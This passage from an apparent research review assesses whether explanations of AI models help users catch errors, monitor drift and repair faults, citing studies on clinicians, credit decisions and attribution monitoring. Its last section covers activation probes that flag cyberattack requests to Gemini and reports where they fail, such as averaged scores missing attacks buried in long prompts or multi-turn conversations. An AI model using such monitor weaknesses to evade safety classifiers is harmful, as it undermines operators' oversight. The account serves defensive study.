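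Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this skill. Suppose a system answers yes or no and is right in a share $a$ of cases. If a user accepts a share $A$ of its right answers and overrules a share $R$ of its wrong ones, the share of cases that end with the right answer is

$$aA+(1-a)R$$

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and its user accepts 90% of its right answers and overrules half of its wrong ones. Together they are right in 86% of cases. If an explanation only makes the user accept more answers, raising acceptance by 5 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, their combined accuracy rises to 90%, but the user now accepts 55 wrong answers in every 1,000 cases instead of 50. If accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, the explanation has made the system less safe.

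A study may miss this harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. The formula then reduces to $A$, so anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects and recommend testing it.

### Clinicians and a biased model

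The best test in medicine used models that researchers had deliberately biased. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be a cause.

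The clinicians judged two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with it. The model was systematically biased in three of those six. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the model's answer.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
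| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' own University of Michigan, gives the example of a biased model that looked at low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team thought the explanations made such bias obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have, and the explanations did little to prevent this.

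In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians with explanations were 2.3 points more accurate on the biased cases than those without them (interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit is still possible, so the paper's conclusion that explanations did not mitigate the harm is slightly too firm. But even a 7-point benefit would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without any AI.

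The table also suggests how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If the model is biased for a share $p$ of patients, its gains and losses with explanations cancel out when

$$4.4(1-p)=9.1p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.33$$

Without explanations, the same calculation gives about 0.20. On these central estimates, a model with explanations could be more biased before it did more harm than good, but the intervals are too wide to rely on the difference. A hospital that knew its model was biased for a fifth of its patients should repair or withdraw it anyway.

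The clinicians were answering an online survey, not treating patients, and their median age was 34. Specialists who read X-rays every day might have understood the explanations better, but a smaller experiment with specialists also found little benefit. In that study, described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. Over 875 readings, the prediction added about 45 correct answers and the map about 7 more, though the map's contribution could be due to chance. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

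Only eight of the studies in that review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias, and some of those eight measured people's opinions. In one, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for understandability and trust.

The results for heat maps may not apply to language models, which can explain a diagnosis in words that doctors may find easier to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier research mostly measured whether the diagnoses were correct and neglected how the explanations influenced doctors.

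### Seeing the whole formula

People who prefer readable models could reply that heat maps are poor explanations, and that users would catch more mistakes if they could see exactly how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version published 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a simple linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Both versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

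The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Anyone who could see the formula had the information needed to notice this weakness.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's prices. For ordinary apartments, they followed those prices about as closely as people who saw an eight-input black box. But for the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the model's price less than people who didn't. The researchers then varied the design to find out why.

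| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the formula reduce correction of the three-bathroom price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to a tenth, closer to US norms | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning; no clear effect with it |

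The experiments also show that whether a model helps depends on the case. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, though they would have done even better by copying its estimates exactly. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced, people without a model did better. An average over all the apartments would have hidden the cases where having the model made people's estimates worse.

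The fourth experiment is better evidence for a remedy than the third because the researchers assigned the warning at random, whereas the third experiment differed from the first in several ways, including a much shorter training phase. Overall, the warning led people to deviate more from the model's inflated prices, so it may also help with black-box models. But giving the warning requires knowing which cases are unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect them, though that model could also make mistakes.

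The participants were members of the public doing one unfamiliar task, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms at once. The researchers designed the difficult apartments by reading the formula to see how much it would add for extra bathrooms. A readable formula can therefore help someone who studies it before release, yet make mistakes harder to notice for someone who uses it on one case after another.

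### Applicants and the lender's logic

The largest recent experiment concerned the people an AI system affects. In *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for a credit card. Each participant saw five applicants' profiles, each with the lender's decision and an explanation. Participants knew that the algorithm could make errors. They had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

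The researchers built the algorithm, a short decision tree, from real credit files. It predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause:

- The algorithm used wrong data, which recorded a debt collection account that the applicant had never had.
- It relied only on debt collection accounts, although the applicant earned £180,000 and was using just 11% of the available credit.
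- It ignored relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

Participants could check the first error directly by comparing the explanation with the profile. For the other two, they had to judge whether the algorithm's logic made sense. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four explanations:

| Explanation | Contents |
|---|---|
| Data list | All the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants |
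| Factors | Only the data that the algorithm considered, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt |
| Combined | The factors, with sources and averages added |
| Combined with rule | All of the above for those factors, plus the exact rule behind the decision |

Only the data list didn't explain how the algorithm used the data. People who saw it made the most correct judgements overall. The last three columns of the next table show the difference from the data list in percentage points.

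| Outcome | Data list | Factors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Accepted a correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted a correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged neglect of a relevant factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
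| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Considered the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic were more confident and caught fewer of its errors. The combined explanation with the rule was the worst at helping people challenge unsound logic, yet a lender that tested its letters by asking customers whether they felt well informed would choose it.

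Some of the differences are too small to matter much. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the researchers had agreed with policy and academic experts that 5 points was a meaningful effect. The 2-point gain in catching wrong data and two of the three overall losses are smaller than this, but the losses on the two errors of logic are all larger.

Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 applications and ignores a relevant factor in 100 of them. If real applicants behaved like the participants, 51 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants would challenge the decision after seeing the data list, but only 31 would after seeing the combined explanation with the rule. The lender would also receive about 114 challenges to correct refusals under either explanation, so the combined explanation wouldn't reduce unnecessary work for its staff.

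The comparison isn't entirely fair to the fuller explanations. Every participant could see the £280,000 income in the profile, but only the data list repeated it beside the average income of past applicants, about £43,000. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it. People who saw the data list may therefore have done better because it drew their attention to the income, rather than because it gave less detail about the algorithm's logic.

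Comparing the combined explanation with and without the rule avoids this problem, because the two versions were otherwise identical. Adding the rule cut detection of reliance on one factor from 71% to 59%, of the neglected factor from 36% to 31%, and of wrong data from 95% to 93%. The rule stated exactly what the algorithm had done, so an unfaithful explanation didn't cause these drops.

Every group received an explanation, because Belton and colleagues thought that asking people to judge a decision with no information about it wouldn't be very informative. The experiment can therefore show which explanation worked best, but not whether any of them was better than none.

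The task was also artificial. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if it disagreed with their own prediction of missed payments. But a cautious lender might reasonably refuse someone with a recent debt collection account, even if that person had a high income. Three of the five decisions were wrong, probably a much higher share than most applicants would face. Real applicants also know their finances and have more at stake.

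### Why people who know more may correct less

Belton and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results, though they didn't design the experiment to test either. The first is that mistakes are harder to find when there is more to read. This fits the small gain in catching wrong data, since the fuller explanations listed fewer items in these cases. It also fits the apartment experiments, where people who saw the eight-input formula made the worst predictions, and a warning helped people notice what they had overlooked. But it can't explain why shorter lists made people worse at spotting a neglected factor.

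The second is that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it, instead of asking whether the rule is sound. An example from Pafla and colleagues shows how this could happen. They describe an imaginary clinic that scores patients with chest pain:

$$s=1.0\,(\text{abnormal ECG})+1.0\,(\text{raised troponin})+0.5\,(\text{over 65})-1.0\,(\text{clear non-cardiac cause})$$

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a blood marker of heart damage. Each item counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, and patients who score at least 2 see a heart specialist the same day. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5, and a raised troponin result brings the total to 2.5. Pafla and colleagues prefer this kind of rule to a chatbot's reasons because staff can change one item and know exactly what will happen.

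A patient over 65 with raised troponin and a normal ECG also scores 1.5 and doesn't get the urgent appointment. The rule makes it easy to catch a mistyped test result, but a nurse who checks this patient's sum will find it correct and may take that as proof that the decision is right. A doctor who had never seen the rule might instead ask why someone with a sign of heart damage has to wait.

The FCA experiment offers some support for this explanation, because showing people the rule did the most harm where the algorithm had correctly followed faulty logic. People who saw the factors or the rule were 16 to 18 points better at naming the most important factor. They had learned how the algorithm worked, but this didn't make them better at questioning it. Of those who saw the rule, 34% knew that the algorithm only flagged risky applications for a person to review, compared with 46% of those who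 saw the data list.

A third possibility is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. The evidence is mixed. Pafla and colleagues cite studies in which explanations such as saliency maps increased overreliance when the output was wrong, and some of the data scientists in the 2020 census experiment trusted a tool partly because it produced charts. But in the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input formula followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-input black box. They were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second experiment found no clear difference even in confidence. The biased diagnoses also misled clinicians no more with an explanation than without one.

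### More accurate explanations

Inaccurate explanations can't be the whole problem, because the apartment formula and the credit rule were both exactly right. But Baer and colleagues found in 2026 that an explanation's accuracy still matters, by having people use heat maps of varying correctness to predict a simulated AI's answers.

| Share of the highlighted area that was correct | Predictions that matched the AI (chance is 50%) | People who named the right pattern |
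|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference in performance between the groups with 100% and 85% correct explanations could be chance. Below 85%, understanding largely disappeared, and nobody in the lowest two groups predicted more than 75% of the answers. Raising correctness from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference. If the same holds for real tools, a more faithful method may not help users until it is nearly perfect. An organisation also can't find out whether the explanations help by asking users, because people's ratings of them tracked performance only when the heat maps were fully correct.

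Even with perfect heat maps, nearly three quarters of participants couldn't name the pattern the AI was using. The experiment didn't test whether they could catch the AI's errors.

Wrong explanations may also do lasting harm. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style. Incorrect written explanations made people worse at the task both while they used the AI and later when they worked alone. In another experiment they cite, by Morrison and colleagues, incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds, and non-experts' accuracy fell the most.

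### Making errors easier to check

Explanations can also help. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which they reduced overreliance or improved decisions. One plausible reason is that some explanations make an output cheaper to check. A user who weighs effort against benefit will check an output if

$$c<pL$$

where $c$ is the cost of checking, $p$ is the chance of finding an error and $L$ is the loss that finding it would prevent. Suppose a full review of a refused loan takes a bank employee 20 minutes and finds an error 5% of the time, and the bank values correcting an error at 100 minutes of work. The expected benefit is only 5 minutes, so the employee will accept the refusal. If an explanation names one debt record that takes 2 minutes to look up, and that record is wrong in 3% of refusals, the expected benefit of 3 minutes makes the check worthwhile.

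This easier check can find only errors in the debt record. An explanation that only repeats the model's reasoning doesn't reduce the work of checking, because the employee still has to do the full review. The FCA results fit this account. Between 92% and 95% of participants caught the wrong data, which they could compare with the profile, but only 31% to 51% caught the neglected factor. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

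The inequality also implies that people will check less as a system improves, because $p$ falls. They will also check less if someone else bears the loss. A rejected loan applicant has more reason to look for an error than the employee who processes the rejection, which is a good argument for sending applicants the data the lender holds about them.

Another remedy is to make users decide before they see the AI's answer. The third apartment experiment supports this, though not conclusively. A radiologist who writes down a diagnosis first can't simply adopt the model's, and has a reason to investigate if the two differ. But this takes as long as working without the AI, so a hospital that bought the system to save time may not accept it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's inner workings until a user asks for them. This would take almost no effort, but they didn't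 test it.

Some regulators doubt that a human reviewer is enough of a safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. A bank that employs someone to approve each refusal should at least find out how often that person catches a wrong one. It can add a few known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

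## Whether explanations improve monitoring and repair

A person who checks one output at a time may not notice that the whole system has got worse. A broken sensor, a redesigned form or a new kind of customer can make a model's predictions less accurate without making any single output look strange. Monitoring is supposed to catch this, but the true outcomes often arrive late, as with loans.

Ordinary monitoring software avoids the delay by comparing each input's live values with its values in the training data. This can catch some of the faults that Hodge and colleagues list, such as a blurred camera or a module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. However, inputs change constantly, and many changes make little difference to the predictions. Data scientists in the 2020 interviews wanted to know which drifting inputs mattered to the model, and attribution monitoring is meant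 to identify these inputs.

### Tracking attributions over time

The software calculates feature attributions for a sample of training cases and for recent live cases, and raises an alert if the two sets differ too much. It needs only the inputs and the model, so it can run before anyone knows the true outcomes.

Products differ in how they measure the change. Google's compares the average size of each input's attribution, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, according to Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*. Amazon's compares rankings, and AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates this with an imaginary college admissions model:

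| Input | Attribution in training data | Attribution in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Write $f_i$ for the input in place $i$ of the training ranking, $f'_i$ for the input in place $i$ of the live ranking, and $a(f)$ for an input's attribution in training. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}=\frac{0.05/1+0.50/1.58+0.70/2}{0.70/1+0.50/1.58+0.05/2}\approx 0.69$$

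A score of 1 means that the order hasn't changed, and the software raises an alert if the score falls below 0.90. Live attributions affect the score only through their order, so if all three fell to a tenth of their training values, the score would still be 1, even though the model had almost stopped responding to its inputs. Google's measure would detect that change. AWS closed its monitoring product to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for it.

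Taly and Sato describe an incident at Google in October 2019, when an alert showed an engineer that one input to a content recommendation model had suddenly become less important, while the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. The engineer quickly retrained the model, which then relied more on two other inputs, and its accuracy recovered. An infrastructure migration had left the first input missing from many cases.

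In this case, an explanation tool led someone to repair a system that served a very large number of people. But a count of missing values would probably have revealed the same fault. Taly and Sato also had a reason to choose a successful example, because they were announcing that Google now offered this monitoring to its cloud customers.

They also give an example of a fault that attributions miss. The right answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but the model copies the first input.

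| Period | Inputs, in equal numbers | Right answers | Model's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 100% |
| Live | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0% |

The first input takes the same values in both periods and the model ignores the second, so the attributions don't change even though accuracy falls to nothing. An ordinary check on the second input would show the problem at once. Taly and Sato therefore advise monitoring both attributions and inputs.

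### The swapped operating rooms

Where true outcomes arrive quickly, a hospital can attribute the model's error to the inputs, instead of its prediction. SHAP then divides the error $\ell$ on each case as

$$\ell(f(x),y)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is the expected error when one knows none of the inputs, and $\phi_i$ is the share of input $i$. A negative share means that the input made the prediction better.

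In an invented example, a model predicts how long an operation will last using only the room number. It predicts 100 minutes for room 6 and 160 for room 13, and the rooms are equally busy. An operation in room 6 takes exactly 100 minutes. Without the room number, the expected error is the average of 0 and 60, or 30 minutes. With the correct room number, the error is 0, so the room's share of the error is −30 minutes. If someone has swapped the two room labels, the error is 60 minutes and the room's share is +30.

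In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues (2019) tried this on four years of data from two large hospitals. They trained a model on the first year to predict how long procedures would take, then ran it on the other three years as if it were in use. Two thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13.

The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but the chart for room 6 showed when it began, because the room's share changed from negative to positive. The two rooms handled a small fraction of all procedures. If that fraction were 2% and the error on those procedures doubled, the overall error would rise by only 2%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. Monitoring the inputs would also miss a swap between equally busy rooms, since each label would appear as often as before.

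The charts also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. The share for general anaesthesia jumped because a broken link in one hospital's record system had left the type of anaesthesia blank. Another chart showed that information about treatment for an irregular heartbeat had once improved the predictions but gradually began to make them worse, because the treatment had become quicker as the hospital adopted new catheters and changed its staffing.

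These are good examples of errors that an overall average hides, but the researchers tested on old records and did not change a live system. They also knew which chart would show the swap, whereas a hospital would not know this in advance. If it watched 200 charts, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, it would get at least one false alarm in $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%, of weeks. A simple chart of the average error in each operating room would probably have exposed the swap too.

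### Earlier warnings or fewer false alarms

Attributions can contain information that predictions don't. Mougan (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, used US census data and a model that predicts whether someone's journey to work takes over 20 minutes. Mougan then used a second classifier to distinguish Asian from Black residents. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, when it used the model's predictions, and 0.68 when it used the attributions. The model was giving the two groups similar predictions for different reasons. Monitoring only the predictions would miss this difference, although the difference might be harmless.

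In earlier work on artificial data, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2022) found in *Explanation Shift* that changes in attributions can be a better sign of declining performance than changes in inputs or predictions. They added that no single measure will be best for every kind of change. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) describes one alternative that uses no explanations and instead estimates accuracy from a model's own confidence. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence each, about 900 should be right, provided its confidence is still reliable on the new data.

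In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, a preprint from October 2026, Szandala and Raczkowski tested whether attributions change before a model fails. They studied models that classify networks of points and links, such as Bitcoin transactions. If a model can recognise fraud from either of two patterns and one slowly disappears, its predictions stay right as long as the other remains, but its attributions shift to the remaining pattern immediately, which gives the operator a warning.

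The researchers simulated several changes, running each 30 times. They counted a failure when the share of the model's sets of possible answers that contained the right one fell below about 90%.

| Change | Median timing of the alarm from their main attribution signal |
|---|---|
| Points in one pattern disappear | 13 steps before failure |
| Links in one pattern thin out | 9 steps before |
| Points disappear while irrelevant links appear | 8 steps before |
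| Links move to new points | 14 steps after |
| Both patterns collapse at once | 1 step after |
| Background links become denser | No alarm, although all 30 runs failed |
| Harmless change | No alarm |

The warning also depended on the model. Only 18 of the 30 trained models could rely well enough on the second pattern alone. When points disappeared, the median warning was 29 steps for those 18 models, and there was typically no warning for the other 12. After seeing the results, the researchers added a second attribution signal. It gave early warning when links moved to new points and caught 29 of the 30 failures from denser background links.

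Ordinary monitoring warned at least as early as attribution did. Szandala and Raczkowski set each monitor's threshold so that it gave no false alarms on the harmless change. A monitor that only counted each point's links then gave 8 steps of warning, compared with 3 for the main attribution signal. It also detected the denser background links.

When researchers added gradual changes to real Bitcoin data, the attribution signal warned 27 steps ahead and gave no false alarms in 15 runs without any change. The monitor of links warned 32 steps ahead but gave two false alarms. The thresholds weren't equally strict, so the difference in false alarms is only suggestive. The period covered by the data also included a real change, when the authorities shut down a darknet market, but none of the signals that work without true outcomes gave a warning.

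### Finding the broken input

Attributions can also help engineers trace the cause of a known problem. Meta's advertising models can use thousands of inputs from hundreds of data pipelines. A wrong input changes which adverts people see, and the models then learn from people's responses to those adverts, so a small fault can spread. Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues (2024), in *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI*, describe how Meta's engineers look for the cause:

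1. They take a sample of cases from the hour with the problem and from the same hour a day earlier.
2. They replace one input at a time with a default value and record how much the prediction changes.
3. They rank the inputs by how much their importance differs between the two samples.
4. An expert investigates the top 30.

The researchers compared the attribution method with a ranking that takes less computation, based on how each input's correlation with the prediction had changed. They used 11 cases, 10 of them simulated. The attribution method put 15 of the 22 corrupted inputs (68%) in its top 30. The correlation method couldn't handle one case, and in the other ten it put 7 of 20 corrupted inputs (35%) in its top 30, compared with 13 for the attribution method. The attribution method found at least one corrupted input in every case. One is often enough, because inputs that fail together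 usually have the same cause.

The method clearly outperformed correlation, though 11 cases is a small sample. In several of them, the corrupted inputs were missing altogether, and counting missing values might have found those without any explanation. The method also requires a lot of computation, as one comparison for a model with about a thousand inputs takes some 20 million predictions.

Meta also tried running the method continuously to raise alerts before anyone noticed a problem. The engineers found it hard to distinguish corrupted inputs from ordinary changes in the data or in people's behaviour, so many alerts were false. They kept running it continuously because they could use the results to investigate known problems.

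### Repairing the model

Once staff know which input has failed, the repair may not involve explanations. Google's engineer retrained the model. At Meta, after two corrupted inputs had changed predictions by almost 9%, the engineers added a step that rescales the network's internal values so that extreme inputs would do less damage.

An explanation can also lead to the wrong repair. SupportLogic's *Explainability in Machine Learning*, a blog post from a company that predicts which customer complaints will escalate, warns that the inputs at the top of a SHAP or LIME list may not have caused a wrong prediction. In one of the company's cases, a fully automated process would have released a "fix that fixed nothing". *DriftGuard* (2026), which presents a system for supply-chain forecasts, however, claims that changes in SHAP values guide repairs better than errors alone.

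A shortcut is harder to repair than a broken input, because the model has learned a real pattern in the data. Someone can edit a readable model by hand. In the additive model for pneumonia, a doctor could set the asthma term to zero, but other inputs linked to asthma might still lower the predicted risk. Zero is also a guess, because no one can tell from the records how many asthmatics would have died without intensive care.

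The repaired model would probably do worse on the hospital's own test data, which contain the same pattern. This can happen after any repair of a shortcut. In the invented X-ray example, a repair that made the model rely on the lungs instead of the scanner's mark would lower accuracy by five points at the first hospital and raise it by 35 at the second. A developer who tested the model only at the first hospital might undo the repair.

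The simplest repair for a mark that always appears in the same corner is to cover that corner in every image, in training and in use. This won't work for a shortcut without a fixed location, such as the pinkness of the skin.

Developers can also penalise a network for using the wrong pixels, as Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017. Training then minimises

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_j\Bigl(A_j\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\sum_k\log p_k\Bigr)^2$$

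where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $A_j$ is 1 for pixels it should ignore and 0 for the rest. The derivative measures how strongly the probabilities respond to a slight change in pixel $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weakness is that a network may barely respond to a slight change in the mark and still respond when the whole mark disappears. Its saliency map could then look correct while the shortcut remained, so the developer should also cut the mark out and see whether the answers change.

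Rebalancing the data needs no explanation. Suppose the first hospital has 2,000 training images:

| | With the mark | Without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 900 | 100 |
| No pneumonia | 100 | 900 |

If each image in the two small groups counts nine times as much as each of the others, the mark becomes equally common among sick and healthy patients. A model that relies on the mark is then right only half the time in training, so training favours models that look at the lungs instead. Developers can also retrain only the network's last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers compute, on images where the mark doesn't predict the diagnosis. This takes less computation, but it works only if the earlier layers already detect signs of disease.

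The best repair depends on the shortcut and the data. Rebalancing can deal with pinkness, which nobody can outline in pixels, as long as someone has measured it. But rebalancing needs at least a few images that break the pattern. The COVID-19 researchers had none, because their positive and negative images came from different sources. They could hide the shortcuts, penalise the model for using them or collect new data. An explanation may help someone discover a shortcut, but a developer with images from a hospital where the mark is unrelated to the diagnosis could retrain the last layer without knowing about the mark.

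Developers can also correct a model's outputs without finding the fault. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates did this by adding two small models to a skin lesion classifier, which cut dangerous errors by 34.1%. The same approach cut them by 12.6% on images of prostate tissue and by 7.7% on pictures of cats and dogs, where the serious error was to confuse the two species. Only the cat and dog test used newly collected pictures from the web. The benefit may shrink when the data change, which is when a hospital would need it most, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

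### From faster diagnosis to fewer failures

The harm from a failure depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a fault affects 100 customers an hour, and staff take 24 hours to notice it, 6 to diagnose it and 2 to repair it. It would affect 3,200 customers. A tool that halved diagnosis time would reduce the total to 2,900, while an alert that halved the time to notice the fault would reduce it to 2,000. Early alerts could therefore prevent more harm, but in Meta's experience attributions were more useful for diagnosis than for early alerts.

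Vishnampet and colleagues say that having attributions ready helps engineers find a cause faster, but they don't report how much faster. Taly and Sato don't say how many false alarms Google's engineers received for each real fault. Neither company's researchers report whether failures became rarer or stopped recurring, so their accounts are evidence that the tools can help during an incident but don't show whether they reduce the number of incidents. A company with hundreds of models could test whether attribution alerts help by turning them on for a random half of the models and comparing how long failures last and how often they recur in each half.

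Some monitoring of explanations is meant to forecast when a firm is likely to fail an audit, rather than to find faults. Pathak tracked the share of a fraud model's decisions that the firm using it couldn't explain well enough for auditors, and reports that it rose almost linearly by 0.008 a week over a year. That would be a rise of about 0.42, but the share was only 0.23 on the day of the audit, so the reported trend can't be right for the whole year.

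## Whether reading inside language models changes the answer

Banks explain their models partly because supervisors ask about them, but AI laboratories study the inside of their own language models without comparable demand. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Neither law prescribes interpretability. The new US model risk guidance for banks excludes generative AI.

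Compliance alone therefore can't explain why the laboratories pay for this work, and if the tools do little for safety, the law isn't the cause. The laboratories may have motives besides safety, such as impressing customers or attracting researchers. The work can still end up in a compliance document, because California lets developers publish the information it requires in a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks.

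### Probes as alarms

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at every layer. A probe learns from labelled examples how to weight those numbers. The simplest kind averages a score over all $n$ tokens:

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ stands for the activations of token $j$ at one layer, and $w$ for the weights. If $f$ exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. Running the probe takes very little computation because the model has already calculated the activations.

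*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now uses such probes in public versions of Gemini, its language model. Averaging a probe's scores over every token worked badly on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 4.5, but in a prompt of 100,000 tokens it is −0.99, and the probe misses the request. The researchers fixed this by averaging over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest result.

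| Classifier | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, very long prompts | Attacks missed, conversations of several turns | Harmless coding requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.05% |
| Probe with windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The improved probe came close to the language model's overall accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the prompts where the probe was unsure, about 8% of the total. It had a lower error rate than either alone, although the uncertainty was large.

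False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would include 100 attacks. The improved probe would catch 91 of them, based on its detection rate for short prompts, but would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set the threshold.

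These probes are among the few explanation tools shown to operate in a product the public uses, though the published figures come from test prompts and don't show how many attacks the probes have stopped. A probe flags requests that look like attacks but gives no reasons, so Google can judge it as it would any classifier, by counting misses and false alarms. This avoids most of the difficulty with faithfulness, but it also makes the probes' success weak evidence that understanding a model makes it safer.

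Probes are less useful where a simpler signal exists. *Detection Without Correction*, a preprint from April 2026, found that in models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) about as well as a probe, or better. Attempts to correct the answers by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations, failed in all seven models tested. The probe's remaining advantage is that it can detect a hallucination before the model has produced any text.

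### Splitting activity into features

A probe can find only what its designers gave it examples of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that needs no such examples, so in principle it can reveal a fault that nobody suspects. It learns a large dictionary of patterns $d_i$ and rewrites the activations $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Training rewards a close match and penalises large values of $a_i$, so most $a_i$ are zero for any given token. Each pattern is called a feature, and $b$ is a constant. A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. If these all mention cities, the label might be "city names".

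Each feature's label is a guess from examples, and there are many features to label. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder with 131,000 features for each layer of a fairly small model.

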